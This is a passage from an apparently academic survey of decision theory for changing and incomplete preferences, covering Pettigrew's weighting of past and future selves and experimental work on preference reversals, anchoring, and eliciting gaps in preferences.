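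He does keep one idea from it, that beliefs and values need different treatment. Someone deciding for a group can use her own beliefs once she has taken account of the others', because they are all trying to find the truth. But if the members want different things and she uses only her own utilities, they can fairly complain that she has ignored them.

### A weighted average over selves

Pettigrew treats Aneri's past, present and future selves as members of a group for whom her present self decides. Let s be a complete course her life might take, including how her values develop. Its utility for the purpose of deciding is

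U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s),

where U₁, …, Uₙ are the utility functions she has at different times in that life, and the weights α₁, …, αₙ add up to 1. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value of U, using her present probabilities.

Suppose Aneri now values police work at 4 and conservation at 7, but would value them at 9 and 5 if she became an officer. Suppose also that she ignores her past selves. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same, so her present and later selves both value that life at 7. If she gives her present self a weight of α and her later self a weight of 1 − α, police work is worth 4α + 9(1 − α), which is more than 7 only when α is below 0.4. With equal weights it is worth 6.5, so she should choose conservation. The value of 5 that she would give conservation as an officer doesn't affect the result, because she never becomes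 an officer if she chooses conservation.

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. If we plot the utilities of the two selves as points at (4, 7) and (9, 5), their weighted averages are the points on the straight line between them. For any point off that line, some point on it is closer to both selves, so only a weighted average can be a good compromise. The argument doesn't determine which weights to use, and it takes the two selves' utilities as given.

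The result can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with two friends, Maura and Noni, who may see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city.

| | Biography | Drama | Going, given her own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maura, 75% sure it is a biography | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Noni, 75% sure it is a drama | −5 | 3 | 1 |
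| Average | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both value staying at home at 0. If we average how much each values going, they should go, but if we average their utilities for each kind of film, they should stay at home, whichever film it is. Pettigrew prefers the second calculation because the friends agree about going only by accident, for opposite reasons. He acknowledges that his method for a single person can also give different results when outcomes are described differently. To fix this, he proposes describing outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of the person's selves ever cares about. Aneri would therefore need some idea of what she might one day care about before she could set up the calculation.

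### The search for a common scale

Averaging also requires Aneri's selves to measure utility on the same scale. To see why, suppose her values will shift towards conformity whichever job she takes, so the same two selves judge both jobs.

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 7 |
| Later self | 9 | 5 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.5 | 6 |
| Later self, with numbers halved | 4.5 | 2.5 |
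| New average with equal weights | 4.25 | 4.75 |

Halving the later self's numbers doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it changes the advice from police to conservation. The two selves' preferences therefore don't determine an average, even if they are complete. We also need to know how strongly one self wants something compared with the other, and we couldn't make that comparison between Nora and the second traveller. R. A. Briggs raised this difficulty for different selves of one person in 2015.

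One simple way to set the scale is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. If the two jobs are the only outcomes, each self gives 1 to the job she prefers and 0 to the other, so the jobs tie however strongly either self feels. But if the later self thinks of a nightmarish third outcome, which she would have put at −7 on her original scale, the nightmare gets 0, police work stays at 1, and conservation rises from 0 to 12/16 = 0.75. Conservation then beats police work by 0.875 to 0.5 on average, although nothing about the jobs has changed. Pettigrew rejects the rule because people can't make their lives better or worse just by imagining more extreme possibilities.

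The economist John Harsanyi hoped to get a common scale through empathy. Someone who knew Ben and Camille well could compare being Ben in one situation with being Camille in another. Her preferences over lotteries between these outcomes would put Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale. Aneri could try this with her own selves at different times, but Pettigrew doubts that people can do it when it matters most. A childless man, for example, would have to compare being his present self and losing his job with being a father whose child has lost a job.

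Another idea comes from Jacob Ross's work on people who are unsure which moral theory is true. It takes two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves and uses them as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a temperature scale. Eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla ice cream don't provide these points for Aneri, though she might say that joining the police hasn't changed how much she values either one. A full description of each outcome includes the rest of her life. As an officer, she eats the ice cream in a career she has come to love, so the whole outcome is worth more to her than it used to be. At most, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same.

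A constant difference gives the two selves' scales the same unit but not the same zero. If both selves judge both jobs, a common unit is enough, because adding 2 to the later self's numbers raises both averages by 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But in the original case, the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police. Adding 2 to the officer's numbers then raises the average for police work from 6.5 to 7.5 and leaves conservation at 7, so the advice changes from conservation to police work. When a choice affects which selves will exist, their scales also need a common zero.

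Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in utility over time with a difference in utility at one time. Suppose that Aneri currently assigns 2 to a call-centre job, 4 to police work and 7 to conservation. Later, as an officer, she judges that police work has risen by the old gap between conservation and the call centre, which was 5. Her later utility for police work must then be 4 + 5 = 9. If she also judges that conservation has fallen by the old gap between police work and the call centre, which was 2, her later utility for conservation must be 7 − 2 = 5. These two judgements fix both the unit and the zero of her later utility scale.

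Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such judgements. But an officer whose utilities are 9 and 5 makes exactly the same choices as one whose utilities are 4.5 and 2.5, so the judgements have to rest on memory and introspection, or on other signs of strong desire, such as the disappointment and hope that Pettigrew suggests. Aneri must also predict, before she becomes an officer, what judgements she will make as one. And if utility functions only summarise preferences at a given time, these judgements can't be right or wrong.

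### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people in Aneri's position can know their later utilities. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach us things we can't learn any other way. For example, a scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room would learn what red looks like only when she left. Paul holds that some people similarly can't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one. If their utility for parenthood depends partly on what it is like, they can't work out the expected utility of having a child.

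Paul keeps expected utility theory but proposes that people ask how much they value discovering what parenthood is like, regardless of whether they will enjoy it. Pettigrew replies that this leaves out enjoyment, the consideration that caused the problem, and that one could just as well ignore everything except the moral value of having a child.

His own answer is to treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty, as he did with Vegemite. He supposes that 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. A woman who adopts these figures as the probabilities for her own case gets an expected utility of

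0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If she values remaining childless at 0, she should remain childless. The calculation requires the parents' utilities and hers to all be on the same scale, so the scale problem arises between different people as well as between one person's selves.

Paul objects that someone who decides this way is deferring to other people's values, and that the decision isn't really their own. Pettigrew answers that the woman is using other parents as evidence about herself. She differs from someone who settles a moral question by following the majority, because the majority's view isn't evidence of what that person thinks is right.

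Moss objects to the quality of the evidence. She holds that probabilities can amount to knowledge, and that only those that do can give someone a reason to act. The woman belongs to many groups besides parents in general. She may be an adoptive parent, for instance, or have little family support, and the figures for those groups may be quite different. Moss concludes that because the woman can't rule this out, she doesn't know that the 30%, 60% and 10% apply to her.

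Pettigrew agrees that a prospective parent shouldn't copy the overall figures without considering the other groups she belongs to. But he says her probabilities would then be unjustified, whether or not they could count as knowledge, and that she can correct the mistake. If she is anxious and suspects that anxious people find parenthood harder, she can estimate how much harder and adjust the figures. Her probabilities are then justified, even if some factor she has never considered prevents them from being knowledge. Requiring knowledge as well would be too strict. A doctor then couldn't rely on a trial in which a treatment cured 98% of patients, because her patient also belongs to other groups.

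Paul and Moss both accept relying on other people's reactions when little is at stake, as in a choice between Vegemite and Marmite. So neither objection shows that an untried experience has no utility for a person. Pettigrew notes that Paul sometimes suggests the stronger conclusion that the utility isn't settled until after the choice. To establish that, she would have to rule out accounts on which the utility is already settled but unknown to the person. If utility measures pleasure, for example, there may already be a fact about how much pleasure a person would get from being a parent.

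### Judging a life from inside it

Difficulties can remain even if we know every utility function a person might have. Suppose a woman knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, uses this case to argue that her preferences provide no stable standard of what is better for her. He adds that we risk incoherence if we hold both that preferences determine what is better for a person and that desires determine what is good for her.

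Some invented numbers show how the two ideas can conflict. A positive number means she wants a life, and a negative number means she is averse to it.

| | Her attitude to married life | Her attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | +1 | +3 |
| If she stays single | +1 | −2 |

If she marries, she will want her life, so married life is good for her. If she stays single, she will be averse to her life, so single life is bad for her. A good life must be better than a bad one, so married life must be better for her. Yet the preference she would have as a married woman implies that single life is better.

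One way out is to ignore what she would think of the life she didn't lead. Bykvist (2006) argues in *Prudence for changing selves* that such attitudes are irrelevant to what a person prudentially ought to do. This leaves +1 for marriage and −2 for single life, so she should marry, even though she will then wish she hadn't. Pettigrew's method similarly leaves out the officer's view of conservation, but it counts Aneri's present view of police work because her present self is part of both lives. Both approaches have to compare the attitudes of selves who could never exist together, such as a married self and a single one.

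### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew finds few rules about how much weight each self should have. He thinks rationality doesn't require equal weights, because they could leave people estranged from their own decisions. Someone may share few memories, beliefs or values with the person he will be in fifty years, and that person's wishes may feel to him like a stranger's. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary for general readers, Pettigrew describes the limits on the weights as something like moral duties. We owe some weight to future selves because our decisions affect them, and to past selves if we benefit from their sacrifices. He accepts that these duties still leave a wide choice of weights.

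In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that this freedom limits the theory's practical use. In the published book, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours Fernando's present values, partly because people are more closely connected to their present selves. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's method allows either answer, so it doesn't help her choose between them. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could give much better guidance.

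The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that people may care less about selves to whom they are less closely connected. Arif Ahmed objects that this leads to dynamic inconsistency. Some connections, such as the memory of scratching one's nose, vanish within minutes, while others last for years. The self of an hour from now is therefore much less connected to the present self than the self of a minute from now is. Between two selves about a year away, the same gap in time would hardly affect how connected each is to the present self. Someone who discounts the future in line with these connections will therefore reverse his plans, as Leila does, and others can exploit him.

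Pettigrew illustrates the exploitation with a man whose friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning he prefers *Hamilton*, so he pays a little to get that ticket instead of a free one for *In the Heights*. By the afternoon his preference has reversed, and he pays a little more to swap. He ends up with a ticket he could have had for free.

Weighted averaging exposes Aneri to the same treatment if she always favours her current self. Suppose again that her values will shift whichever job she takes, and that at each date she gives her current self a weight of 0.75 and her other self 0.25.

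| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25 | 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5 |
| Later | 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75 | 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.5 |

She would pay for the conservation job now and pay to leave it later. Constant weights would prevent this, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to set them is to make them equal, which brings back the problem of estrangement.

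Pettigrew answers Ahmed by denying that people are irrational just because someone could exploit them. He contrasts changing preferences with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a man is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. He will buy one bet and sell another that together lose him at least £5, whatever Andi's height. His beliefs are open to criticism because other probabilities would serve him better, averaged over all the bets he might face, however tall Andi is. Pettigrew argues that nothing similar is true of the theatregoer. If the theatregoer had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have avoided paying twice. But if his friend had offered him a single choice in the morning, that preference would have got him the musical he actually likes less in the morning. No standard independent of his changing preferences shows which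 result is better.

The ticket scheme also works only if the man doesn't foresee his change of mind. It would not meet Gustafsson's condition for money pumps, that the agent knows every offer in advance. If the man knew in the morning that he would swap in the afternoon, he would take the free ticket for *In the Heights* and keep his money.

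## Experiments on whether people can rank their options

Aneri knows how much she values each job, and Omar knows exactly where the gaps in his preferences begin and end, but real people may know neither. Some experimenters have looked for evidence of this by asking people to rank the same options by two methods and comparing the answers. Others let people decline to rank a pair and record how often they do.

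### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose the bet they would rather play and later put a price on each bet separately. Someone with a single utility function would ask a higher price for the bet she would rather play.

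In the first experiment, 173 male students chose from six pairs like this one, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The students did not play for real money. Most chose each kind of bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Two more experiments produced the same pattern, now known as preference reversal.

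| People | Prices | Safe bet chosen: priced the long shot higher | Long shot chosen: priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling, real | 56% | 11% |

Selling prices provide a cleaner test than buying prices. Expected utility theory allows some reversals between choices and buying prices, because a buyer's payment comes out of whatever she wins, but it allows none between choices and selling prices.

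Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could explain the results. Suppose a proportion p of people's true preferences favour the safe bet, and people make mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p), which was 0.295, 0.315 and 0.27 in the three experiments. These values are impossible, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half. Setting p to one half doesn't fit the data either, because both kinds of reversal would then be equally common, and they were not. The students also weren't close to indifferent. They rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their ratings for the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed their preference and 3.06 when they did not.

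Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. This hardly matters for a bet that almost always pays $4, but it inflates the price of one that pays $16 a third of the time. When people choose, they can compare the two bets feature by feature instead of starting from the prize.

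The third experiment gave its 14 participants a reason to answer honestly. Each man stated the lowest price he would accept for a bet, and a roulette wheel then produced an offer. He sold the bet for the amount of the offer if it was at least as high as his price, and otherwise he played the bet. Overstating his price could only make him miss offers he wanted to accept, and understating it could only make him sell for too little. Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Eleven of the men still reversed at least once.

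The experimenters then tried to talk these eleven men out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after hearing that they could become victims of a money pump, while two refused to change anything. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student prices a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, though he has chosen the safe bet all three times. Lichtenstein points out that he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for 401, losing 149 points each time. He follows the argument and admits that something doesn't fit, but he doesn't know which answer to give up. He would still be happier playing the safe bet, and he doesn't think the long shot is worth as little as 399.

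In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They used real payments, among other changes, but the reversals persisted. On their measure, which has since been criticised, payment made reversals more common. Grether and Plott conceded that, taken at face value, the results suggest that people are not optimising anything even in the simplest choices.

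In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman argued that the reversals occur mainly because the method of asking changes the ranking, especially by leading people to overprice long shots. Payoffs count for more when people must answer with an amount of money. The paper concluded that violations of transitivity or independence could not adequately explain the reversals, and neither could a failure to treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a simple lottery. These results count against the less drastic explanation that people have complete preferences that violate some other condition of expected utility theory. If the method of asking does change the ranking, a utility function estimated from prices and one estimated from choices may rank the same bets differently, even when the same person provides both sets of answers within an hour or two.

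### Prices that depend on an arbitrary number

A person's valuation can also shift when the question stays the same. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Students with numbers above the median would pay 57% to 107% more than those with numbers below it, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

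Psychologists call the arbitrary number an anchor. A shopper might take a suggested price as a hint about quality, so Ariely and colleagues also used an experience that people could judge for themselves. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. A third group was given no anchor. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound again. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group with no anchor. All three groups demanded more for longer sounds, and the differences between the groups did not shrink over nine rounds.

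In another version, groups of six to eight people bid against one another to be paid for listening. Bids converged within groups but not between groups with different anchors. The average payment for a sound was 59 cents in groups with a $1 anchor and 8 cents in groups with a 10-cent anchor.

Another experiment varied the order of the anchors. Some people heard three different sounds with anchors of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others heard them with the anchors reversed. For the third sound, the people who had started at 10 cents wanted 45 cents after considering an offer of 90, while those who had started at 90 wanted 63 cents after considering an offer of 10. If people had been treating the anchors as information, the order should not have mattered.

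Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer often starts with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone asks whether she would pay $25, the range doesn't determine her answer. Once she has said yes, she will usually be consistent and pay at least $25 for a better bottle. Someone with a gap in her preferences would behave the same way if she filled it at the first question and remembered her answer. An economist who estimated her utility function from her later answers would find it well-behaved, even though two digits of an identity number had helped to determine it.

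The effect does not always appear when others repeat the experiment. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares the original study of products with similar ones by Bergman and colleagues (2010) and by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), and adds new experiments.

| Study | Participants | Source of the anchor | Effect on willingness to pay |
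|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 business students, US | Social Security number | Significant for all six products |
| Bergman and colleagues | 116 undergraduates, Sweden | Social security number | Significant for five of six |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 undergraduates, US | Random number from a computer | Significant for none of six |
| Yoon and colleagues | 392 undergraduates, US | Both | Strong, near the middle of the earlier results |

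Neither the source of the anchor nor whether the study was run in a classroom or a laboratory explained the differences, and Yoon and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect did depend on where the anchors fell relative to the prices people would ordinarily pay. This fits the idea of a range, since people can tell whether they would pay a price far outside it.

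Results for selling prices are weaker. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate the experiment with unpleasant sounds. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price. They wanted to see whether trading in a market would weaken the anchor's effect, but they found no effect even before trading. For lotteries, Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring, according to the abstract that Jason Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. This matters for utility theory because economists use lotteries to measure utility. Anchoring is therefore good evidence that many people lack a precise money value for ordinary goods, but it gives no reliable estimate of how imprecise their values are.

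### Constructed, discovered or noisy preferences

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from such experiments. The first is that people construct their preferences as they answer, so before the question there was no fact about which bet or price they preferred. If so, an agent may have no utility function until someone asks. The second is that people have preferences but need practice to discover them, in which case the function exists but early answers are poor evidence of it. The third is that people have stable preferences and express them with random errors, so on this view an observer can recover the function by collecting enough answers and modelling the errors.

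The effect of the order of the anchors is the best evidence that people construct their preferences, because a first answer with no basis in taste influenced what they later said about different sounds. In some cases people may not even know whether they like something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which people who had sampled an experience still had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad.

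But people don't construct every part of a valuation. In one experiment, the first three digits of people's Social Security numbers influenced how much they charged to listen to a sound. Those with higher numbers demanded $5.76 on average and those with lower numbers $3.55. The digits had no detectable influence on where people ranked the sound in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. These people could apparently compare one nuisance with another but were unsure how to compare a nuisance with money.

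The evidence that people discover their preferences comes mainly from repeated markets. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how payment, repetition and feedback affect reversals inside and outside markets. Collins and James (2015) note that this work made reversals less frequent. Other researchers found that reversals were much smaller in dollar terms when they used prices from the end of a series of auctions instead of the beginning. But practice does not always help, since nine rounds of listening to a scream did not reduce the influence of the first anchor. Ariely and colleagues' bidders also moved closer to the others in their own group, but everyone in a group had seen the same arbitrary number, so this convergence did not show that they had discovered what silence was worth to them.

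Random error can explain reversals only in a more complex model than the one Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected, which assumes that a person is equally likely to make a mistake whichever bet she truly prefers. Errors in pricing could be lopsided. Nobody will ask much more than $4 for a bet that can pay only $4, while an error in pricing the long shot could add several dollars. Collins and James allow for such errors by combining random choice with an effect of the method of asking. But once the errors depend on the question, an observer can't tell from the answers alone which question reveals the true preference.

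Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) say in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them and have more stable ones once they gain experience. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a constructed preference persists for months.

### The width of a gap

A reversal can show that something is wrong with a ranking, but not whether the person has a gap. For that we need a measure. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose one based on sure amounts of money. Take a lottery L, and suppose the agent prefers L to any sure amount below c₁ and prefers any sure amount above c₂ to L. The incompleteness of her tastes at L is

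m(L) = c₂ − c₁,

the width of the range of sure amounts that she can rank neither above nor below the lottery. If her preferences are complete, c₁ and c₂ are both equal to her certainty equivalent, the one sure amount she values exactly as much as the lottery, and the measure is 0.

Suppose Omar has a set of two utility functions for money, u(x) = x and u(x) = √x, and L gives an even chance of £100 or nothing. Under the first function, L is worth £50. Under the second, its expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is the utility of £25. Omar therefore prefers L to anything below £25 and prefers anything above £50 to L, so m(L) = £50 − £25 = £25. The measure grows with the stakes, so the economists Danan and Ziegelmeyer divide it by the difference between the two prizes, which gives 0.25.

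Karni and Vierø measure gaps in beliefs by comparing a bet on an event with lotteries that offer the same prizes at stated chances. Nora put the chance of the ferry strike ending by June at between 0.3 and 0.6. She cannot rank a bet on it against any lottery with a winning chance in that range, so her measure is the width of the range, 0.3. If Omar shared her uncertainty, a bet paying £100 if the strike ended by June could be worth as little as £9 to him, using the utility function √x and a chance of 0.3, or as much as £60, using the utility function x and a chance of 0.6. His overall incompleteness for that bet would be the difference, £51.

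The measure counts every amount for which the agent has no strict preference, so Karni and Vierø also need to distinguish indifference from incomparability. They call an agent indifferent between two options only if anything she strictly prefers to one she also strictly prefers to the other. This generalises the small-improvement test. If she strictly prefers £41 to £40 but not to the lottery, she is not indifferent between the lottery and £40.

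Finding this range is difficult because people have to report it honestly. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) asked people to compare a fixed lottery with a list of rising sure amounts, and let them say on each row that they were unsure. Participants also named a best estimate within the unsure range, and only that estimate affected their payment. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that someone who reported a range twice as wide with the same best estimate would have earned the same. In a similar task, Agranov and Ortoleva let people choose the probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, of getting the lottery instead of the sure amount. Many people randomised over wide ranges of amounts. This method uses real incentives, but someone who likes randomising would produce the same ranges as someone who couldn't rank the options.

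### Skipping and postponing choices

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to avoid this problem by not paying people for the choices they made. They asked over 1,300 people online to rank pairs of lotteries that depended on the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day. One lottery, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Nielsen and Rigotti used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then paid the person whatever the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they had never seen. Participants could skip any pair they didn't know how to rank, and the researchers left skipped pairs out of the estimate. Indifference was a separate answer.

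In the main sample, 39% of people reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. People who reported gaps did so in only about 7% of their comparisons. They took longest over the pairs they couldn't rank, which tended to be lotteries that differed a lot from each other. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of people reporting a gap rose to 76%.

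The same people also ranked the options in the same pairs without being able to skip or report indifference. They violated transitivity far more often in this version, and the gaps and indifference they had reported earlier explained about a third of the violations. Between the two versions, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference, which Nielsen and Rigotti treat as indirect evidence of a gap. Only 2% of people showed neither direct nor indirect evidence of a gap.

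The 98% figure is weaker evidence than the 39% who reported gaps directly. Someone with complete preferences who errs on 5% of questions has a 92% chance of erring at least once in 50 questions. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that errors may explain some reversals. In support of their reading, they found that people reversed most often on the questions where other people most often reported gaps. But this correlation does not rule out random errors, because they should also be most common on hard questions.

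The experiment also compared tastes and beliefs as sources of gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti asked people how likely the word of the day was to be a verb and whether they were certain of their estimate. Of those who were uncertain, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were certain. When Nielsen and Rigotti replaced the word with an event of known probability, which left no room for gaps in beliefs, the same percentage of people reported gaps. They conclude that most of the gaps came from people's attitudes to risk, which are part of their tastes.

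In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object that the payment scheme gives people no strict incentive to be truthful. They also point out that the scheme always picks one option, so a person who would strictly prefer to toss a coin has no way to make it do so. She might skip the question for that reason, even though she can rank the options and the coin toss.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked students in St Andrews to choose between real headsets. The students saw 26 menus of two to five headsets, selected to be similar in price but hard to compare. Some students had to choose from every menu. Others could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end. One in four students won a headset from a randomly picked menu. In the second of two experiments, winners lost 50 pence from an £8 payment if they had postponed the choice, and £6 if they had chosen and then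 changed their mind.

An indifferent student would have had no reason to postpone, because she could have picked any of her favourite headsets and kept the 50 pence. Students who could postpone were generally more consistent in the choices they did make, as one would expect if forced choices between incomparable headsets caused the inconsistencies. Those who postponed also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. A model of complete preferences fitted most of these students' behaviour less well than a model in which people choose only when one option is at least as good as all the others.

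These gaps concern tastes for goods, though a student might also have been unsure how a headset would sound. In the first experiment, students could try the headsets before their final choice, so they may have postponed to learn more about them. The second experiment removed this possibility. Halevy and colleagues think that other explanations remain for any design that lets people postpone, including a later experiment by Gerasimou. People's tastes might change between the two choices, or they might expect to learn by thinking longer, or they might value flexibility for its own sake, like Kreps's diner. The results show some evidence of learning, since the students who had to choose became more consistent as the experiment went on. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponement alone is not enough to identify incomplete preferences.

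Researchers who look for gaps in people's preferences also need to know how often people are indifferent. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people select any number of options from each of 50 menus of gift-card pairs. At the end, each person received a pair from one menu picked at random. Anyone who had selected everything on that menu received a random pair from it. Everyone else made a final choice and lost money if it was not among the pairs they had selected earlier. Selecting everything therefore risked a less-liked pair for anyone who preferred some pairs to others, but carried no such risk for anyone who was indifferent between them all.

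Gerasimou found that 100 of the 138 people came close to maximising a utility function, meaning that removing at most 15 of their 50 answers would make the rest fully consistent with one. For 83% of them, the best-fitting function included at least one tie, and the average number of ties was more than three. Experimenters who treat every hesitation or change of answer as a missing preference will therefore misclassify some indifference. Gerasimou's design can produce the opposite error because it does not let people report that two options are incomparable. A person torn between two gift cards may select both, and the analysis then records a tie.

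### Telling a gap from a taste for randomising

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for incomplete beliefs. People chose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. In the first urn, the number of red balls was known and fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five over 21 questions. A colleague had filled the second urn in secret, and its contents stayed the same throughout. On each question, people could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

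Someone with a single estimate for the second urn could be indifferent on at most one question. If she thought it gave her a 0.5 chance, for example, she would prefer the first urn if it offered 0.55 and the second if the first offered 0.45. A cautious person who values the second urn by the worst chance she thinks plausible could also be indifferent on at most one question, because she still compares the urns using one number for each. But about half the participants said they were indifferent on several questions. We would expect this of someone who thought the chance lay between 0.35 and 0.65 and could not narrow it down.

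Cettolin and Riedl also replaced the second urn with a sure payment. Hardly anyone then gave the indifferent answer more than once, which makes it less likely that carelessness or an inability to notice small differences in chances explained the earlier indifferent answers. It also suggests that few people had wide gaps in their tastes for risk. This conflicts less than it seems to with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that tastes were the main source of gaps, because someone who reports gaps in 3% of comparisons would report only 0.6 on average in 21 questions, too few to stand out in Cettolin and Riedl's test. The same person could easily have wide gaps in beliefs about a secret urn and occasional gaps in tastes.

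Participants might still have avoided choosing because they liked leaving the choice to chance. More flexible models of complete preferences allow an agent to value a random mixture of two urns above either urn, because the mixture reduces her exposure to the unknown one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore added an experiment to test whether people would pay to keep the random device. Someone who strictly prefers the mixture should be willing to pay a little for it, while someone who cannot rank the urns has no reason to. Of the people who had repeatedly avoided choosing, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences and about a third as if they liked randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both descriptions. If these proportions apply to the original sample, about a quarter of all participants had incomplete preferences by this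 test, rather than half.

Halevy and colleagues designed a test that does not depend on willingness to pay. They showed people two shapes and offered the same cash prize for a correct bet on which was larger. Everyone prefers more money to less, so any difficulty in choosing between the bets has to come from beliefs about the shapes. For each bet, people reported what chance of winning the prize would make a lottery as good as the bet, and they could give a range instead of a single number. The computer then drew a lottery. If its chance of winning was above the range, they received the lottery, and if it was below, they received the bet. If it was within the range, a coin toss decided. Finally, people chose between the two bets directly or mixed them in any proportion.

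Someone with one probability for each shape would report single numbers that add up to 1. Suppose instead that a woman reports a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for each bet. A taste for randomising can only partly explain this. Faced with a lottery with a 0.54 chance of winning, she has chosen a coin toss between the lottery and the left-hand bet over the lottery alone, and she has done the same with the right-hand bet. If her preferences are complete and she likes mixing, she should also find a coin toss between these two coin tosses at least as good as the lottery.

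This double coin toss gives her a 0.52 chance of winning, which is less than the lottery's 0.54. Half the time she gets the lottery, which adds 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27. The other half of the time she gets one of the two bets, each equally likely, and exactly one of them wins whichever shape is larger, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So no complete and transitive preference that favours mixing can explain her answers, as long as she prefers a larger chance of the prize. If her preferences are incomplete, her answers are consistent, since she never judged the coin toss better than the lottery and took it only because she could not rank the lottery against the bet.

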